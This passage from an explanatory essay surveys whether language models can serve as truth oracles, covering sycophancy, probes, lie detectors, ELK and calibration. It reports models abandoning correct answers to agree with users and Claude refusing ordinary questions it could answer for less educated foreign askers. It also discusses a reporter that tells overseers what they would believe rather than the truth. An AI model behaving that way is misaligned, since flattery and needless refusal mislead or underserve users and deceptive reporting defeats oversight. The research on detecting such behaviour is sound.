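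The models behaved differently when the user objected after they had answered. If the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. All the post-trained models dropped correct answers more often than their base models did, in most cases on more than half of the questions where they had been least certain. When the user instead named a different answer, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. Most switched almost as often when they had been nearly certain as when they had been unsure. Qwen2.5 Instruct switched much less often when it had been certain, so post-training does not always produce this behaviour.

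Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, appear to contradict the result on base models. They followed three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through each stage of training. Under pushback, the base models abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time, and the finished models did so 43% to 68% of the time. But the pushback was stronger, because GPT-5.5 wrote a series of rebuttals that went from a simple objection to an argument and a citation.

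One base model, Llama 3.1 8B, appears in both studies, and its results suggest how to reconcile them. In the test by Yao and colleagues, it gave up no more than about a fifth of its correct answers after a bare objection, but about half when the user named another answer. It changed its answer 59% of the time under Yang and colleagues' escalating rebuttals. In ordinary text, a correction with reasons and a source is often right, so a concession is a plausible continuation. A concession is much less plausible after a bare "are you sure?" The comparison is only approximate because the two studies also used different questions and scoring methods.

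Memory features could let an opinion from one conversation influence answers in another. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalised models often give answers that match a user's earlier statements rather than the facts. Simulated users, played by a language model, learned facts less accurately from a personalised model than from an ordinary one.

### Prediction, approval or caution

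The common explanations for these effects are that models predict the replies such people usually get, that training rewards models for pleasing raters, and that models withhold answers as a precaution.

The base-model results support prediction as the source of some asker effects, since base models defer to claims in a prompt without having been rewarded for it. Prediction also easily explains the Popov case. The evidence for it is weaker for the biographies, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested only post-trained models. Prediction does fit their finding that GPT-4 and Llama did significantly worse for less educated askers only on the TruthfulQA questions chosen because GPT-3 had failed them, where a popular misconception is most likely to compete with the truth. But a model trained to please raters who believe those misconceptions might show the same pattern.

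For approval to matter, the reward has to favour agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among those that earn high reward. In the standard method with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of reply y, r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 40% of the time, and that agreement earns enough extra reward to triple its odds. The model will then agree 67% of the time. If the reward favoured corrections instead, the same training would reduce agreement.

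Yang and colleagues found some support for this in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity associated with agreeing with users, and the replies that preference training favoured lay further along it, on average, than the rejected ones. Yet preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. After training on example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. The set of example answers was also 7 to 43 times as large as the preference data.

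This doesn't rule out the influence of raters, because other models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had been through preference training themselves. But the largest later increase in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points in OLMo 3, is hard to attribute to raters because it came during a final stage of training on checkable rewards.

Approval is also an indirect explanation of the biography results, because Jimmy and Alexei state no opinion about the questions. The model would have to infer which misconception they hold and then repeat it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters with little expertise may reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs. To produce the biography effect, those raters' prompts would also have to show their lack of education, so that the model could learn when to give such answers. The biography experiment does not measure this.

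Caution can explain only part of the results. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign askers, compared with 3.6% in the control, and the researchers counted refusals as incorrect. For the five biographies of such askers with exact published scores, Claude's accuracy fell by an average of about 11 points across the two question sets. The 7-point rise in refusals could account for well over half of that drop, if Claude would otherwise have answered those questions correctly.

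Some of the refusals were protective. Claude told one asker that a technical question seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village, and that it didn't want to mislead them by guessing. It also refused to answer less educated askers from Iran or Russia on subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy. It answered the same questions correctly for other askers, so it was withholding information it had.

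But some of the losses in accuracy must come from wrong answers rather than refusals. Claude refused less educated Americans only 3.0% of the time, slightly less than in the control, yet its accuracy for them still fell by 3 to 4 points. GPT-4 refused fewer than 0.2% of questions whoever was asking, and it also did worse on TruthfulQA for less educated askers in the main experiment.

Newer models also seem to become more cautious when given a biography of the user. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adding a generic biography made GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, among others, less likely to carry out harmful tasks. This caution is usually welcome, but it could also lead a model to refuse an ordinary question about anatomy.

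None of the three explanations covers Llama's poor science scores for an educated American, or OLMo 2's response to a dialect it didn't associate with any group. In those cases, the extra or unfamiliar text may have disrupted the answer.

A better experiment would give the same biographies to a base model and each of its post-trained versions, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. It would describe the user in the third person, so that the model doesn't treat the description as its own role, and include an irrelevant passage of the same length as a control. If prediction is responsible, the base model should already give less educated askers more wrong answers. If raters are responsible, the gap should grow during preference training. If caution is responsible, the model should refuse rather than answer wrongly. If any extra text disrupts the model, the irrelevant passage should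 reduce accuracy as much as the biography does.

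## Does the model hold one set of facts whatever character speaks?

In the biography experiment, Claude refused to answer some people's questions but answered the same questions correctly for others, so it had the information even when it refused. If this is typical, only the output varies, and someone could try to build an oracle by reading the facts from the model's internal activity. But if each character has its own facts, there may be no single set of beliefs to read.

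### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem of reading them with the AI-guarded diamond vault mentioned earlier. A predictor receives camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program then chooses the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond while a hacked camera still shows it on its pedestal. To predict that footage, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere, even though the tampering isn't visible on the screen.

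The obvious remedy is to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. People can provide training answers only for simple cases where they are sure what happened. Training could then produce a direct translator, which reads the diamond's location from the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would conclude.

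The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in every case that people can judge, so they have the same training loss. When a theft fools the viewer, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Any mistake in the training answers favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a proposal that uses two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it isn't. A human simulator must answer the same way in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by reacting to some other difference between the worlds. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from the same group, sets the narrower goal of distinguishing predictions that the diamond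 will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay.

A language model acting as a human simulator would give the answers that informed people accept, much as Scientist AI might learn to predict its labeller. On a question nobody can check, that answer could be very different from what the model's own information implies.

### How to train a linear probe

A linear probe is about the simplest reporter one can build. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements. They ran each statement through the model and recorded the internal activity at one layer when the model reached the last token. That gives a long list of numbers, h, for each statement. The probe then calculates

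P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A standard fitting method, logistic regression, finds the w and b that best predict the labels. The language model itself doesn't change. Researchers usually then test the probe on subjects that were not in its training set.

If the probe works on new subjects, true and false statements of those kinds differ along a particular direction in the model's activity. But that direction could represent how widely people believe a statement, or how likely the statement is to appear in text, rather than whether it is true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) cites an early probe whose outputs also correlated with sentence length and word frequency.

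A working probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, and testing that requires an intervention. Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama 2 13B's representation of a premise towards "false". A probe's estimate of the probability that conclusions supported by that premise were true then fell by about ten percentage points. So the direction they shifted it along plays some part in how the model gets from a premise to a conclusion.

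Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, while avoiding 50% for each. It needs no labels, so it can be used on questions nobody can check. But the probe may not track truth, because many other things also reverse when a sentence is negated, including whether a person mentioned in the text believes it. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that for any probe found this way, another probe that classifies statements arbitrarily has the same loss.

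### Steady probes and varying answers

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), supports the idea that a model holds one set of facts even when its answers vary. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, the TruthfulQA questions along with a sentence saying who the user was, using 18 identities such as a teenager, a Hindu and someone with a PhD. Accuracy differed by up to 3.8% between identities.

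The researchers also trained probes on the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Probes on the ten best heads distinguished true answers from false ones with an average accuracy of 86% to 87% for every user identity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the user's identity affects the model's answers but doesn't distort the facts it represents.

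The figures don't fully support this conclusion, because an oracle has to give everyone the same verdict on each question, and overall accuracy doesn't measure that. A probe that is 86% accurate for two identities might make the same mistakes for both, or it might be wrong about a different 14% of the questions for each, in which case its verdict would change on 28% of them.

Averaging over ten heads also hides some variation. Relative to the average, answer accuracy varied 3.4 times as much as probe accuracy. If the heads' errors were independent, averaging alone would reduce the variation by a factor of about 3.2. Their errors are probably not independent, since the heads process the same text, but the difference in variation is still weaker evidence than it looks.

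Removing irrelevant identity details before the model answers is a simpler remedy for this kind of variation than a probe. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the average deviation between identities fell from 0.89 to 0.15 percentage points. Instructing the model to ignore the details reduced it only to 0.73.

### Truth directions that change with the conversation

Other experiments suggest that whether a probe classifies a statement as true depends on the surrounding text. Some dependence is reasonable. For example, the premise that December is winter in New York should lower the probability assigned to the claim that New York's shortest day is in June. But when Schouten and colleagues replaced the relevant premise with an unrelated one, or with random characters, the probe's output often changed about as much as it had with the real premise. The effect was smaller for probes trained on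 statements with premises. The experiments used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that are now several generations old.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a more striking change in the post-trained model Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on basic yes-or-no questions, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The probe then scored false answers as more factual than true ones. It had apparently learned to detect the answer that fit the context, which is normally the true one.

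So they trained another probe that also had to work on opposite day. Then they replayed a conversation in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe still separated true from false answers to general questions, but on questions about chakras it scored the false answers higher than the true ones. The model's own answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to zero on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

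In another replayed script, two AIs argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's results changed back and forth with the side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The role the model plays therefore seems to matter more than what it has just read. Smaller Gemma models changed less, so the problem may grow with model size.

The researchers tried only a few conversations, and questions about an AI's consciousness have no agreed answers. The chakra result is harder to dismiss, but it could mean either that the model's facts about chakras changed with the role or that the second probe, like the first, had learned something that usually, but not always, coincides with truth.

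### Probes tested on flat-earthers and phrenologists

Better probes can help separate these explanations. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a phrenologist and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They collected 8,916 responses, half from these characters and half from the ordinary Assistant, and tested eight earlier probes and a new one.

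In the easier test, each false answer followed a character's prompt and each true one followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. In the harder test, both answers followed the character's prompt. In another test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank the true answer, "(13)", above "[11]", which was false but followed the instruction.

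The table gives the probe's AUC on Llama 3.3 70B, meaning the chance that the probe scores a true answer higher than a false one. If the AUC is below 0.5, the probe more often scores the false answer higher.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
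| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The new probe was trained partly on questions where the prompt told the model to answer wrongly, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its success with the characters is more informative, because none of them appeared in its training. Even while Llama was generating arguments that the Earth is flat, its internal activity still differed between the true answer and the false one. Some results that look like changing beliefs may be failures of the probe used, and running the new probe on the chakra conversation would be a good test of this.

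However, von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary Assistant consistently answered correctly. Anyone could get the same information on those questions by removing the character's prompt and asking again. The experiment doesn't show what the probe would do where the Assistant is wrong. There is also at least one confusion that the researchers haven't identified. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

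The method used to create the character also matters. Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures such as Darwin, and probed them on claims those people would have believed, for example that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scored the claims on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the score of these claims by only 0.05. A more thorough method, which also trains the model to reflect on itself as the character, raised it by 0.12.

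The largest change came from a model that was fine-tuned to give bad medical advice and wasn't playing a historical figure. Such training causes broad misbehaviour, much as training on insecure code does. After the fine-tuning, false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

The models' behaviour partly agreed with the probes. When challenged, the lightly trained characters defended their false claims 14% of the time, compared with 62% for the thoroughly trained ones and 56% for the misaligned model. So light role play mostly changes what a model says, while heavier training can also change which claims its internal activity marks as true. The probe didn't measure only truth, though. The historical claims must have scored about 0.38 before the light training, well above an average falsehood, perhaps because they sound plausible.

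For well-known facts and characters set up by a prompt, the evidence therefore favours the view that the model keeps one set of facts whatever role it plays. That evidence is weaker for the subject of the conversation and for models that have had further training. There may also be no single direction for truth. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a recent hypothesis that models have a range of truth directions, from general ones to ones that apply only to a particular subject. That would fit the finding that a conversation about chakras does not change how the model treats basic science.

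### Confidence before and after post-training

One can look at the probabilities a model gives its answers instead of probing for facts. When we can't check the answers, these probabilities are useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI (2023) found that base models were fairly well calibrated on questions with a fixed set of answers. According to *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the same work found that training on human feedback could damage their calibration by concentrating probability on too few answers.

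Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why prediction should produce calibration. Suppose a base model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. If all the other answers are counted as one, lowering that probability to 60% would cut the model's average log loss from 1.00 to 0.97 bits. Training should make this easy improvement, as long as the model can estimate which answer it will give before it starts writing.

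One study sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family of Mistral models, training on example answers harmed calibration only a little, while training on preferences harmed it a lot. That makes sense, because only training on example answers still uses log loss.

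Reasoning first also worsened base models' calibration on maths problems, but by making them underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even though many of the 50 samples disagreed with it.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same pattern in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, which used the knowledge test MMLU to compare six open models before and after post-training. They sorted the probabilities into ten bands and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap averaged 6 percentage points in the base models and 22 in the chat versions, although the chat versions answered more questions correctly. The gap grew from 6 points to 11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 6 to 42 for Gemma 3 4B.

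Confidence also depends on who seems to be speaking. When the researchers put the same answer in the Assistant's turn instead of the user's, the post-trained models' confidence in it rose by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on how they measured it. In the earlier coin-flip experiment, a post-trained model's probabilities depended on what the Assistant would prefer.

Developers could reward calibration directly. *CALIBER* (2026) describes doing this with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, which state their confidence before and after reasoning. Post-training therefore doesn't have to make calibration worse, but to avoid this it has to reward something besides right answers.

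Even a base model that is well calibrated about text can be wrong about the world. In the earlier lightning example, a perfect predictor that gives the myth a probability of 95% is calibrated about the text but badly wrong about lightning. A test made up mostly of ordinary quiz questions would hardly show the problem, because few of its questions involve popular myths.

### How often models guess

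A model can also reply that it doesn't have the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of the questions it did not answer correctly. In September 2026 the company reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

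Some older models guessed far less often in the company's standings from early 2026, with rates of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus and 25% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Models therefore differ widely in how often they guess when they lack an answer, and newer ones are not always more cautious.

A rate of 51% doesn't mean that 51% of a model's answers are wrong. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
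|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 13% |
| Model B | 30 | 14 | 56 | 20% | 32% |

Model A guesses three times as often as Model B when it lacks the answer, yet its answers are much more reliable. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero but would be useless, so Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals. Model A would score 68 on that index, and Model B would score 16.

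Most tests encourage guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that these tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores higher on average than declining to answer. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, as the Artificial Analysis index does, guessing would raise the average score only when the guess had a more than 50% chance of being right.

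A low guessing rate is useful in an oracle, but it doesn't stop the model from repeating falsehoods it learned from its training text. A model that declines to answer only when it is uncertain will still repeat a myth to which it assigns a probability of 95%.

### Questions nobody can check

Suppose a probe gives a 90% probability that a medieval king ordered a murder, and no surviving document settles the matter. We could treat this as an oracle's answer only if the probe had succeeded on checkable questions where a probe for accepted opinion would fail.

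High overall accuracy wouldn't be enough, because a probe that reads accepted opinion will still score 95% if the accepted answer is wrong on 50 of 1,000 test questions. The probe has to be judged on those 50. One way to create more such questions is to train the probe on labels from people who share a known misconception, using a model that has the evidence against it. A human simulator would repeat their mistake on new questions, whereas a direct translator should contradict them.

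The probe would also have to be fixed in advance and give the same result for each question regardless of which character was speaking, who was asking or what they had discussed before. A probe could have good accuracy under each character and still give different results for some questions. In the toy arithmetic experiment behind the persona hypothesis, the network seemed to compute both the true answer and the false one, and classifiers could recover either. Someone who finds a signal that stays the same across characters therefore still has to show whether it tracks the true answer or the false one.

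The probe's probabilities would also have to be calibrated on those difficult questions, and stay close to the prior where the model has little evidence. Otherwise the 90% might mean only that the story about the king is popular. Finally, changing the representation that the probe reads should change what the model infers from the claim, such as who benefited from the king's orders. If nothing else changes, the probe may be reading a by-product that the model doesn't use.

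The experiments on identity and role play don't meet this standard, because they mostly test whether a probe recovers facts that people already know. Even a probe that met it could just be matching what people better informed than its labellers would say. That might be good enough for mercury in a river, since a well-informed person could take a sample. But it wouldn't settle the question about the king, because the probe would match the judgment of a good historian, and even a good historian doesn't know the answer.
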